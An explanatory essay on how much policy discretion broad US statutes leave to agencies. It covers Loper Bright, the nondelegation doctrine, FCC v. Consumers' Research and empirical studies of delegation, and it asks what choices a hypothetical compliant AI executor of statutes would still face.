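# How much policy discretion broad statutes leave to administrators, and what a compliant AI executor would have to decide

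## What does a statute leave to the people who carry it out?

The US Congress makes federal law by passing statutes, and it leaves nearly all the work of carrying them out to agencies. These range from large departments, such as Labor or the Interior, to specialised bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Some statutes contain exact orders, but many contain a goal and a loose instruction, such as to regulate where "appropriate", set "reasonable" limits, or act "in the public interest". Administrative discretion is the usual name for the freedom that such wording leaves to agencies.

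In a law on aircraft noise, for example, Congress directed the Interior Department and the Federal Aviation Administration to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park. Justice Elena Kagan used this law as an example in her dissent in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court case that ended judges' duty to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The law doesn't specify how much noise is compatible with natural quiet, how much of the park has to be that quiet, or for how many hours a day. Nobody can draw up a flight schedule without deciding these things.

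Each of those questions is a gap: a question that somebody must answer to carry out the statute but that its text leaves open. A delegation is a grant by Congress, in a statute, of authority to an agency or official to make binding decisions. Discretion is the room to choose among options that the statute permits. The three often occur together, but not always. If Congress ordered an agency to pay a fixed sum to everyone over seventy, the agency would hold a delegation with hardly any discretion. A statute may also contain a gap that Congress never meant the agency to fill. According to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, the *Loper Bright* majority insisted on this last point, adopting a scholar's remark that an ambiguity "is simply not a delegation of law-interpreting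 power".

Statutes have gaps for several reasons. In her Supreme Court dissent, Kagan mentions legislators who want experts to fill in part of a scheme, rival camps in Congress who cannot agree and so take their chances with the agency, sloppy drafting, and unforeseen problems that turn up decades later. The majority thought that many ambiguities, perhaps most, are unintentional. This makes it hard to work out what Congress wanted, because on some open points it wanted two incompatible things and on many others it had no view.

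### From the text to the court

An agency has only the power Congress grants it, and Congress must also give it some guidance on using that power, which lawyers call an intelligible principle. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes the main ways an agency can use its power. It can write rules, which are general regulations that bind the public. It can decide individual cases, such as whether to award someone a disability benefit or refuse a licence for a power project. It can also bring enforcement actions against people it finds breaking the statute or its rules. Anyone injured by these actions can often ask a federal court to undo them.

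The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default procedure for making rules, known as notice and comment. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from anyone interested. Under section 553 of the Act, in the U.S. Code (2011), it must consider the comments and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The agency can skip notice and comment for rules that only interpret existing law, for general statements of policy and for rules about its internal organisation. It can also do so where it has good cause to find the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts will not let an agency adopt a final rule that commenters had no fair chance to foresee from the proposal.

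Agencies also send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publication, under an order of President Clinton's that the Congressional Research Service (2021) described as still in effect. If a rule is economically significant, the agency must analyze its costs and benefits and ensure that the benefits justify the costs. An agency that faithfully follows all of these steps, including hearing objections and giving the public its reasons, must still decide what the rule will say.

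Courts review only some agency decisions, and they are least likely to review some of the choices where agencies have the most freedom. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a challenger needs a concrete, personal injury, and the agency's decision has to be final. Courts also decline to review a decision when the statute is so broad that they would have "no law to apply". They usually apply this exception to decisions not to enforce, unless Congress has set guidelines for enforcement, and they have also applied it to an agency's division of a lump-sum appropriation.

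### Five kinds of open decision

"Discretion" covers very different tasks, and it helps to separate them:

1. Finding facts. The Fish and Wildlife Service has to establish whether the gray squirrels of Washington State differ genetically from other western gray squirrels.
2. Fixing the meaning of a word. A "stationary source" of air pollution could be a whole plant or each polluting machine inside it.
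3. Setting a standard or number. EPA has to choose the level of a pollutant in outdoor air that is "requisite to protect the public health".
4. Weighing goals that conflict. The federal board that approves new railways has to decide whether a line's economic benefits outweigh its environmental harm.
5. Choosing priorities. An agency with more suspected violators than inspectors has to decide whom to pursue first.

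A single decision often contains several of these. Another example in Kagan's Supreme Court dissent concerns squirrels under the Endangered Species Act, which protects a "distinct" population of a species. How much a population differs genetically is a question of fact that biologists can measure. Whether living far from other squirrels is enough to make a population distinct depends on what the word means. If geography and genes both count, deciding how much variation to require is close to setting a number, and biology doesn't determine how large a difference must be to deserve legal protection.

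Setting a numerical limit involves a policy choice, even though the number looks technical. American Compass' *Overruling Chevron limits agencies' ability to decide questions of law* discusses a limit, now 200 parts per million, that rests on the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate". It concludes that the best reading of those words permits a wide range of limits. Research can tell an agency roughly how many people will fall ill at 100 parts per million and how many at 200, and engineers can estimate what each limit would cost. The agency must still decide how many illnesses are worth preventing at that cost, and it does so whenever it sets a limit, even if its published reasons discuss only the science.

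### Interpreting a law and making policy under it

Interpreting a statute is working out what it means, while making policy under it is choosing among the options that meaning allows. The distinction matters in practice because the APA sets a different standard of review for each. Under *Scope of review* (2011), section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The section is far more lenient on policy, where the court sets a choice aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful.

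Arbitrary-or-capricious review mostly checks an agency's reasoning. The Congressional Research Service takes the test from a 1983 decision, *State Farm*. An agency fails it by relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or by ignoring an important aspect of the problem. It also fails if its explanation runs counter to the evidence or is too implausible to count as a difference of view. The court may consider only the reasons the agency gave, and may not supply better ones or substitute its own judgment for the agency's. Courts can still block a rule under this test. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an EPA air-pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to adequately answer a public comment.

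The same standard applies when an agency reverses a policy. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* that the agency must give a reasoned explanation for the change but need not show that the new policy is better than the old one. Two administrations can therefore lawfully adopt opposite policies under the same statutory text. This is strong evidence that an official can obey a statute and still not know from it which policy to adopt.

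Sometimes the line between law and policy is easy to see. Before the railway board could approve an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, it had to write a "detailed" statement of the environmental effects. It held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced over 3,600 pages. The statement noted, but did not fully analyse, the extra drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway might bring. A federal appeals court found the omission unlawful and threw out the approval. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). It held that judges decide what "detailed" means, because that is a legal question, but that the agency decides which details belong in a given statement, and courts should not disturb its choice within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

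Other cases, such as "stationary source", are much harder to sort. If the term means the whole plant, a company can offset higher emissions from one machine with lower emissions from another and avoid needing a permit. If it means each machine, permits are harder to avoid and the air is probably cleaner. In 2024 the Supreme Court majority held that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that finding it is legal work however hard the text is. Kagan replied that settling such a term is "often more a question of policy than of law". In her view, a judge who picks one of the two readings is deciding how to balance economic growth against clean air.

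Past cases do not settle the argument. The Congressional Research Service calls the distinction "murky" and notes that the Supreme Court has drawn no bright line. In a 1944 case the Court let the federal labour board decide whether adult "newsboys" were "employees" of the newspaper company Hearst, because it saw the question as applying a word to the facts of a trade. Some scholars think it could have handled "stationary source" in the same way. EPA's rule dealt with who owned neighbouring facilities, how far apart they stood and how industry classified them, and it is hard to believe that those two words already specified all of this. The labour board was ruling on particular parties while EPA was writing a general regulation, but both cases depended on what a common noun covers. In 2015 the Court even applied both kinds of review, the one for statutory readings and the one for policy, to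 a single EPA decision about power plants.

Scholars draw opposite lessons from this. Rubin (2025), in *Chevron Was Not, and Cannot Be, Overruled*, argues that most modern administrative statutes are instructions to an agency and contain few obligatory rules, so a judge looking for the rule in one will often find only a grant of discretion. Cass (2026), in *Stability Within the Judicial Review Pendulum*, thinks the divide between interpreting laws and implementing them is real and explains the Supreme Court's decisions better than the standards the Court announces. But Cass also attributes the Court's repeated changes of standard largely to the difficulty of locating that divide. *Characterizing Agency Determinations After Loper Bright* finds that lower courts have paid little attention to whether a decision counts as legal or as policy, although the answer determines how closely they will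 review it.

Rubin's description fits the Grand Canyon law very well. It fits "stationary source" less well, since a judge can at least test two readings of that term against the rest of the Clean Air Act. Some questions are hard to classify as interpretation or policy, but a judge can still say that a two-page statement is not "detailed" and cannot say how many sightseeing flights a canyon should have. The dispute is mainly about the second item on the list above, the meaning of words. Administrators still have to decide numbers, trade-offs and priorities on either view, because even the 2024 majority accepted that the best reading of some statutes is that Congress gave the agency a choice.

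### The compliant AI executor

For now, a great many people make these choices. Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* when the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, reportedly hoped to replace civil servants with AI. They observed that written law never fully determines what a government does. Officials at every level use their own judgment, and career civil servants usually outlast the president they serve under. If AI systems replaced them, whoever controls the systems could redirect an entire benefits programme or enforcement agency by changing one instruction.

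Their worry is about who gives the orders. But there is a problem even when every order is lawful and the system follows all of them. A compliant AI executor is an AI system that carries out statutes and lawful instructions and pursues no policy aims of its own. This idealisation is useful because it sets aside the fear that the system secretly has other aims.

Suppose a compliant AI system regulated flights over the Grand Canyon. It would read the statute and the case law, measure the noise on the ground, publish a proposal and study every comment. It could then rule out any plan that left the canyon as loud as before or that Congress gave the agencies no power to impose. Many plans would remain, differing in how many flights they allowed and over which parts of the park, and most would survive in court if the system explained them properly. A superior might narrow the options with an instruction,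 and the system would still be obeying if it followed it, but an order to "strike a sensible balance" would leave the same choice open as the statute does.

When the law and lawful orders allow several plans, the executor needs some basis other than obedience for choosing among them. Declining to choose also sets a policy on how quiet the canyon should be, because the flights would then continue as they are.

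## How much do federal statutes actually leave open?

The Grand Canyon law might be unusually vague. If most statutes settled the important questions, a compliant executor would rarely need anything beyond the text. Several researchers have tried to measure how much Congress leaves open, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

Delegations are the easiest thing to count. In *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021) examined significant federal laws enacted between 1947 and 2016. Using a database of agencies' regulatory activity and text searches, they found that more than 99 percent of them delegate to an agency. The number of agencies each law gives authority to has also grown over time.

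Agencies have a part in nearly everything Congress does, but the figure doesn't show how much they get to decide. A law counts as delegating whether it leaves them a minor detail or the regulation of a whole industry. In the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1970, for example, Congress wrote the health warning for cigarette packets word for word and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from a fixed date. The Act still counts as delegating, because it confirmed the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive cigarette advertising and left officials to judge whether a warning was "conspicuous". The Grand Canyon law also counts, though it leaves far more for the people carrying it out to decide.

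Counting rules is even less informative. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The 2026 Unconstitutionality Index* (2026) compares the 2,441 rules that agencies issued in 2025 with the 133 laws enacted that year, a ratio of about 18 to 1. But many of those rules were issued under much older laws, and a rule that repeats a figure set by Congress counts the same as one in which the agency chose the figure.

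### Weighing powers against constraints

In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) tried to measure the discretion in 257 important laws from the decades after the Second World War. They based their measure on the power each law gives to the executive and the limits it places on the use of that power.

To measure the power a law delegates, they calculated the share of its major provisions that delegate policymaking authority. A summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 listed 136 major provisions, three of which delegated substantive authority, or about 2 percent. To measure the limits on that power, they identified 14 types of procedural constraint, such as a duty to report to Congress. A law's constraint score is the number of types it contains divided by 14, so a law with seven scores one half (Franchino 2023, *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union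 laws*). On this measure, a law leaves a lot of discretion if a large share of its major provisions delegate authority and it contains few types of constraint.

Epstein and O'Halloran found that the amount of discretion Congress delegated varied widely by subject. Bills from the House tax-writing committee were among those that delegated least, and bills from the Armed Services Committee delegated most. Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent in 1973, which left officials nothing to decide. The 1970 Clean Air Act, by contrast, required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left EPA to define "best".

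The measure has some weaknesses. It gives every major provision the same weight, so a law with a hundred precise provisions and one sentence letting an agency set the standard for an entire industry would appear to leave very little open. The constraint score rises with the variety of constraints, regardless of their strength. The constraints it counts are also procedural, so an agency that reports to Congress every year still has to choose the pollution limit it reports on. In *Data and Postwar Trends*, the chapter that introduces the index, Epstein and O'Halloran accept that it depends to some extent on individual judgment, which they tried to limit with systematic coding rules. Franchino sees hardly any consensus on how best to measure constraints.

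Other researchers have looked for measures that need less reading. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, describe one by Huber and Shipan, who counted the words in delegating statutes on the theory that longer statutes constrain agencies more. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, used software to analyse the grammar of state laws and identify legal provisions, the officials they concern and the actions they delegate. They found that state legislatures wrote more detailed laws after reforms gave agencies more independence. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025), in *Delegation Across Democracies*, fine-tuned language models to find delegating provisions and report high accuracy on landmark American laws. These methods can cover far more legislation than human coders can. But finding a grant of power is much easier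 than working out how many policies it would permit, and a long list of exemptions can have the same word count as a long list of new powers.

### The statutes behind major rules

*The Once and Future Legislature* (Bull 2025) comes closer to that harder question by grading what the statutes tell agencies to do. Bull identified every major rule that agencies issued in 2014 and 2018 and collected the statutory provisions the agencies cited as authority. A major rule is, roughly, one with an economic effect above $100 million a year, or one that greatly raises prices or harms the competitiveness of American firms. Agencies issue 50 to 100 of these a year, out of 3,000 to 4,000 regulations. The two years fall under presidents of different parties, and Bull chose midterm years to avoid the policy reversals of a president's first year and the rush to finish rules in the last.

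Two law students then coded the provisions on 23 measures. The three most important concern the goal of the regulation, its coverage (which activities fall under it) and its stringency (how strict it can be). Each received one of three grades:

- High detail means a quantifiable standard. Examples are an atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million or less, coverage of businesses with revenues of at least $1 million, and a fuel-efficiency standard of no more than 60 miles per gallon.
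- Medium detail means a restriction without a number, such as protecting against "unreasonable risks to public health", exempting "small businesses" or requiring standards to be "technologically feasible".
- Low detail means almost unlimited authority, even if the provision mentions "protecting public health" or the "public interest".

| What the provision specifies | High detail | Medium detail | Low detail |
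|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Coverage | 7.9% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Stringency | 7.4% | 28.8% | 63.7% |

Bull stresses that Congress gave at least medium detail on goals and coverage slightly more than half the time, and on stringency slightly more than a third of the time. But medium detail still leaves administrators a great deal to decide. A requirement that fuel standards be "technologically feasible," for example, rules out only those that no manufacturer could meet. More than nine in ten provisions received a medium or low grade for stringency, meaning they set no numerical bound on how strict the agency could be. Even a high grade may leave a wide choice, since an agency forbidden to go above 60 miles per gallon could still choose 35 or 50.

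Congress also directs how agencies make their decisions. Here Bull reports shares of whole statutes, because a statute usually imposes a given procedure only once. Congress set a timeframe for issuing the regulation in 33.7 percent of the statutes, required a public report on the regulatory process in 21.7 percent and required consultation with another agency in 20.5 percent. It required agencies to solicit public input in 13.2 percent, to consider specific data in 10.8 percent and to use an advisory committee in 7.2 percent. None of the statutes required formal rulemaking, in which an administrative law judge presides over hearings.

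Bull argues that such procedures show what Congress cares about. If factory owners must sit on an advisory committee, Congress presumably wants the agency to consider the effect on industry. The owners' evidence also enters the record that a court will examine. But Bull accepts that the agency can choose whatever policy it likes once it has followed the procedures.

### Testing Bull's figures

Bull doesn't state how many provisions the students coded. All nine percentages in the table fit a total of 215, which would mean that only 10 provisions had a quantified goal. The procedural percentages imply about 83 statutes. Those numbers are reasonable for a study of this kind but too small to support much comparison between fields of law such as environment and education.

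The more serious problem is that the 215 exclude most of the provisions because, as Bull explains in a note, they contained no substantive direction to agencies. Many were no doubt purely procedural, but if some simply gave agencies power to make regulations, the real share of open-ended authority is higher than the table suggests. The table may also overstate that share, because the students graded provisions separately and a vague provision may be less open than it looks when another section of the same statute limits it.

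It is also hard to tell how consistent the grading was. Both students coded everything independently and then compared results to correct mistakes, but they deliberately left differences of judgment in place. Bull gives no rate of agreement and doesn't explain how differing grades entered the percentages. This matters most between the low and medium grades, where the difference is small. An instruction to protect "public health" is graded low, and one to protect it against "unreasonable risks" is graded medium. Yet the Supreme Court has read EPA's duty to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" as forbidding it to consider costs, which is a substantial restriction.

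Bull's sample is also narrow, because it covers only major rules from two years. It excludes thousands of smaller regulations and every power that agencies never used. Yackee and Yackee traced delegations to several agencies over more than forty years and found that only about four in ten authorisations to regulate led to binding regulations. Agencies were more likely to act when Congress made a regulation mandatory or set a deadline, so Bull's sample may contain a larger share of firm commands than the statute book as a whole. Agencies still issued no regulation in a sizeable minority of cases where Congress had clearly commanded one. An executor that obeyed every such command would therefore regulate more than agencies have, and it would still have to decide when to use its optional powers.

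Bull's publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, favours stricter limits on delegation, and Bull argues for them in the same report. That argument depends on a fair share of statutes being detailed, which would show that Congress could cope with a stricter rule, and a generous definition of the medium grade increases that share. There is no sign that anyone adjusted the coding to support the argument. But a reader who thinks "unreasonable risk" gives an agency little guidance could take the same table as evidence that Congress almost never settles the policy.

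### Could Congress write more?

Bull concludes that Congress leaves gaps because it is unwilling to fill them. Bull reasons that if Congress can be reasonably specific in a third to a half of provisions, it can be specific in the rest, and could meet Justice Neil Gorsuch's proposed test, which requires Congress to make the policy judgments itself.

This doesn't quite follow, because Congress may have been specific where the subject was simple or where its members already agreed. Bull anticipates part of the objection and replies that a complex subject doesn't require a complex instruction. Congress can't be expected to know the right concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air, but it could tell the agency to keep reducing them as long as each further reduction is worth more than it costs.

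That is a good reply because such an instruction would greatly narrow the choice without requiring legislators to do any chemistry. Legislators would have to agree on the formula, and the agency would still have to put a value on avoided illness, as it would with any numerical limit. Bull lists seven ways to balance costs against benefits, from not bankrupting an industry to requiring that benefits be much larger than costs. Bull finds that Congress never explicitly adopts any of them, but it does use words like "reasonable" and "feasible". An energy-efficiency law that Bull singles out for its detail lists factors to weigh.

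More detail doesn't always improve a statute. Bull cites a waste law in which Congress specified the layers of lining and drainage for landfills. The prescribed order proved unworkable, and EPA had to add to the design at further cost. Epstein and O'Halloran, in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), cite the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. Legislators had largely let the affected industries write the many exact numbers in that law.

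Bull may well be right that Congress could usually say more. But someone carrying out today's statutes has to work with what Congress did write, and the figures support the more modest claim that the text usually stops well short of a decision.

### Why legislators delegate

Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. To write a detailed law, legislators must gather information, get the text through both chambers and often win votes with favours for particular districts. Delegating the details to officials avoids much of this work, but the officials may pursue their own aims or try to enlarge their budgets. In this theory, legislators care most about re-election and choose whichever method serves them better politically.

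Airline safety is a good subject for Congress to delegate. It needs technical expertise, nobody wins votes for preventing crashes, and Congress and the executive both want fewer of them. But legislators put up with the work of writing detailed tax law because they can give a tax break to a particular industry and take the credit.

Sometimes legislators want a decision made without having to make it themselves. In 1988 Congress was ready to close some military bases, but choosing them would have set members against each other. It gave the job to a twelve-member commission, whose list the defense secretary and Congress could only accept or reject as a whole. Congress also required the savings from any closure to exceed the costs within six years. A congressman had added this neutral-looking condition to protect Fort Monroe, which contained so much waste, including unexploded Civil War shells,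 that the savings from closing it would not have covered the cleanup for at least 25 years. The commission chose 86 bases to close, and Fort Monroe was not among them.

Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, present the reasoning about uncertainty and conflict as a mathematical model. The outcome x depends on the policy p and on a shock ω that Congress can't foresee when it writes the law:

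x = p + ω

The shock is equally likely to take any value between −R and R, so a larger R means more uncertainty. Congress wants the outcome x_C and the agency wants x_A. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one it wants. Congress sets a starting policy and a discretion limit d. The agency observes the shock and can then move the policy by up to d in either direction.

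For simplicity, assume that nobody lobbies. With no discretion, Congress does best by setting the policy at x_C, and its average loss from the shock is R²/3. With unlimited discretion, the agency offsets the shock and always achieves x_A, so Congress's loss is (x_A − x_C)². Congress prefers full discretion to none if its disagreement with the agency is smaller than R/√3, or about 0.58R. Delegation is therefore more attractive when uncertainty is greater or disagreement is smaller. A limit between the extremes lets Congress benefit from some of the agency's knowledge while restricting how far the agency can pursue its own goal.

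The evidence on conflict between Congress and the president fits this fairly well. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegates less and constrains more when the president belongs to the other party. Groll and O'Halloran add that legislators also anticipate lobbying. In the full version of their model, an industry that can lobby the agency cheaply faces weaker regulation, and it may not need to lobby if the agency concedes in advance.

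In the model, the agency's own goal, x_A, determines how it uses its discretion. A compliant AI executor has no such goal, and it couldn't always aim for x_C, because the rival camps that Kagan mentions never agreed on one. Epstein and O'Halloran criticise what they call the "transmission belt" view of government, in which Congress makes the policy and the executive only establishes the facts. They think legislators rarely delegate without constraints, but they point to many cases in which agencies receive real policy choices with very broad guidance or none. An AI built to follow the transmission belt view perfectly would have no policy from Congress to carry out in those cases.

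### The comparison with Canada

American statutes may nevertheless be more detailed than most. Legal Planet's *Does the US have a delegation problem?* draws on a comparison of American and Canadian law that its author co-wrote, and reports that Canada delegates much more. Congress stands out for the number of duties, restrictions, deadlines and reporting requirements it imposes on agencies. An earlier Legal Planet post, *How the filibuster shapes environmental law* (2017), connects the greater length of American environmental statutes to the difficulty of passing them. Both chambers and the president normally have to accept the same text, whereas in Canada a majority in one house is essentially enough.

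Epstein and O'Halloran's theory suggests a further reason. A Canadian cabinet normally has the support of the majority that passes its laws, so that majority has less cause to limit the executive's discretion. Congress often writes laws for a president whom many of its members distrust. The comparison covers only environmental law in two countries, and the Legal Planet author accepts that broad delegation could do harm that such a study would miss. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that vague statutes are a peculiarly American failing, or that an executor working under another country's laws would find fewer gaps.

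## How little guidance may Congress give?

Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not pass it on. This rule, the nondelegation doctrine, allows some discretion because officials need judgment to apply any law. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that once everyone concedes this, the debate is "not over a point of principle but over a question of degree". In practice the courts have let Congress leave officials a great deal of discretion, and many statutes leave agencies to settle the policy.

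### The intelligible-principle test

The modern test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute over import duties. Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide, a chemical, and let the President adjust it by up to half to equalise production costs between the United States and competing countries. An importer who had to pay six cents objected that only Congress could set a tax. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the objection because Congress had laid down "an intelligible principle" for the President to follow. The law left the President little to decide, because the cost difference that officials found determined the duty, within the limit.

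Courts now accept far looser instructions under the same phrase. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the main recent decision, the Supreme Court required Congress to make clear the "general policy" an agency must pursue and the "boundaries" of its authority. Judges also consider whether the standards are definite enough for a court and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them.

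The Supreme Court has struck down only two grants of power to the government for giving too little guidance. Both were in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Great Depression law, and the Court rejected both in 1935. The narrower one let the President ban the interstate shipment of oil produced above state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court objected that Congress had declared no policy and set no criterion for when to impose the ban. The other let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court found few restrictions on these codes and no standards beyond general aims such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy.

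Since then the Court has upheld some very vague wording:

| Year | What the agency had to do | Congress's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Regulate radio broadcasting | The "public interest" |
| 1944 | Set natural gas rates | "Just and reasonable" |
| 1946 | Reorganise utility holding companies | Not to "unfairly or inequitably distribute voting power" |
| 2001 | Limit pollutants in outdoor air | "Requisite to protect the public health" |

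On their own, these phrases give little more guidance than the aims in *Schechter*. But the Court reads them together with the rest of the statute. It has held that "public interest" in a regulatory law takes its meaning from that law's purposes and doesn't mean the general welfare. So a broadcasting regulator couldn't cite the public interest to justify setting a minimum wage.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the air-pollution case, the Supreme Court said that the more power Congress confers, the more guidance it must give. Scalia wrote for the Court that Congress need say almost nothing about how to define "country elevators", which store grain, but must give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the whole economy. The Court still upheld Congress's instruction to EPA. It read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary, and did not require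 Congress to state how much pollution is too much.

The lower court had wanted such a criterion and invited EPA to supply one by interpreting its own power narrowly. Scalia replied that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation that way, because choosing which part of the power to use would itself be an exercise of legislative power.

*Whitman* establishes that larger powers need more guidance, but not how much more. A lawyer who wants to know whether a particular statute gives enough guidance can only compare it with those the Supreme Court has upheld and the two it has struck down for giving too little.

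### A floor and a ceiling

*Consumers' Research* concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, among others. Under a law of 1996, telecommunications companies must contribute to the fund, and they may pass the cost on to their customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter with a simple formula:

contribution rate = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the companies' projected revenue

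If expenses equal a quarter of revenue, a company expecting $100 million in revenue must pay $25 million. For the first quarter of 2022, the rate was 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, asked the FCC to set it at zero, arguing that Congress had unlawfully handed over its power to tax. When the FCC took no action, the group went to court.

Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" to support the programmes, without setting a rate or a maximum. Consumers' Research argued that this set only a minimum, which would let the FCC raise as much as it liked. The Supreme Court disagreed by 6 votes to 3. Justice Kagan reasoned for the majority that a sufficient amount is one that is adequate or necessary for some purpose, so the FCC would break the law by raising twice what it needed, or only half. She used an example from the oral argument, in which a friend who is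 asked to order "sufficient" food for five people orders 500 boxes of pizza, which nobody would think was what the request meant.

The example works because everyone knows roughly how much five people eat. Even so, a friend who orders two pizzas and a friend who orders four could both claim to have obeyed. If the friend could also decide how many guests to invite, "sufficient" would limit very little. Kagan recognised that an FCC that could define universal service however it wanted could collect enough money for either a very basic programme or an extravagant one.

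### What the FCC may fund

The majority therefore looked for limits on the programmes themselves. Congress had named the beneficiaries: low-income consumers, people in rural and other high-cost areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The majority also read the statute's criteria to mean that the FCC can generally subsidise a service only if it is essential to education, public health or public safety, if a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it, and if the FCC can make it available at an affordable price.

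This reading took away discretion that the FCC thought it had. Congress had told it to "consider the extent to which" a service was essential and widely used, and since 1997 the FCC had maintained that it had to consider every criterion but that a service didn't have to meet them all. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, accused the majority of rewriting the statute to save it. He also pointed to a 2017 programme that subsidises internet speeds most households hadn't yet adopted, which the new reading might make illegal. The majority answered that the criteria help define which services the FCC may fund, so "considering" a criterion means checking whether the service meets it.

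Gorsuch probably has the better argument about the word "consider", since courts have usually let an agency weigh a factor it was told to consider and then decide against it. But agencies have to follow the majority's reading, and that reading shows how the nondelegation doctrine can limit them even when every statute survives. Judges who want to avoid striking down a broad law can interpret it more narrowly, leaving the agency fewer options.

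The FCC still has many choices. The majority accepted that the agency may have to decide whether to make a service cheaper through a larger subsidy or to extend it to more people. The FCC's Lifeline programme usually takes $9.25 a month off a poor household's phone bill, and nothing in the criteria favours that figure over $8 or $11. The FCC must also decide what counts as affordable, how large a majority is "substantial" and when a new technology has become essential.

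Congress called universal service an "evolving level" of service, so it expected some of these answers to change. In 1996 the FCC was debating whether to subsidise touch-tone dialling, and by 2011 it had turned the fund towards broadband. The majority thought the programme would have become obsolete without this flexibility. The majority declined to rule on separate provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, so opponents can still challenge those.

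The two sides also disagreed about whether the limits had worked in practice. Gorsuch compared the $2.29 billion paid out in 1998 with the $8.59 billion paid out in 2024, nearly double after inflation. The majority started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that the companies' contributions had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. The majority's starting year seems fairer. But steady spending doesn't prove that the statute constrained it, since the commissioners may have chosen not to expand the programmes.

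### Why a number might constrain less than words

Consumers' Research wanted Congress to set a rate, a cap or something equivalent whenever it lets an agency raise revenue. Kagan tested this proposal with a hypothetical statute that lets the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, which is more than 500 times what the fund paid out in 2024. The proposal would allow that statute because it contains a number, but would reject a statute that set tight limits in words. The $5 trillion cap would leave the FCC free to do almost anything, whereas the word "sufficient" in the actual statute, read together with the list of beneficiaries and criteria, rules out most of what the agency might try.

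Gorsuch conceded part of this. He thought few people would call the guidance sufficient if Congress told the tax authorities only to collect $50 trillion in income tax. But he argued that even a very high cap would help voters. Every member of Congress would have to defend a vote for a possible $5 trillion tax, so Congress would never pass one and would have to choose a realistic figure.

This is a good argument about accountability, but a realistic cap would still leave most of the policy open. Under a $10 billion cap, the FCC would decide how much to raise and whether to spend it on rural networks or poor families' phone bills.

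Gorsuch also made a narrower argument about taxes. He found no case in which the Court had let an executive agency impose a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress, except some property taxes whose total Congress had capped. He distinguished taxes from fees, which are inherently limited because the government can charge only for a cost it bears or a benefit it provides. The majority replied that the Court had refused in *Hampton*, and again in 1989, to create a special rule for taxes. It added that taxes are hard to distinguish from fees, and that Congress has set no number for the charges that fund the Federal Reserve Board and several other agencies.

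### Help from a private company

The FCC gets its projections from the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit corporation owned by an association of telecommunications companies. Its staff estimate the fund's expenses and add up the revenue that contributors report. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had unlawfully passed government power to a private body.

The Supreme Court drew on two older coal cases here. In 1936 it struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. The FCC's arrangement resembles the one upheld in 1940. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can revise its projections and reconsiders from scratch any decision that someone appeals. Under FCC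 rules the company "may not make policy" and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear or doesn't cover a situation.

Consumers' Research objected that the FCC nearly always approves the company's figures. The majority thought this didn't matter as long as the figures needed the FCC's approval to take effect. It suggested that the FCC might rarely revise them because the two bodies discuss the figures informally beforehand, or because the company's task is so narrow.

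The lower court had held that the two delegations were unlawful in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The majority rejected this too, because one doctrine bars agencies from legislating and the other bars private parties from governing, so nearly violating both does not amount to violating either. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

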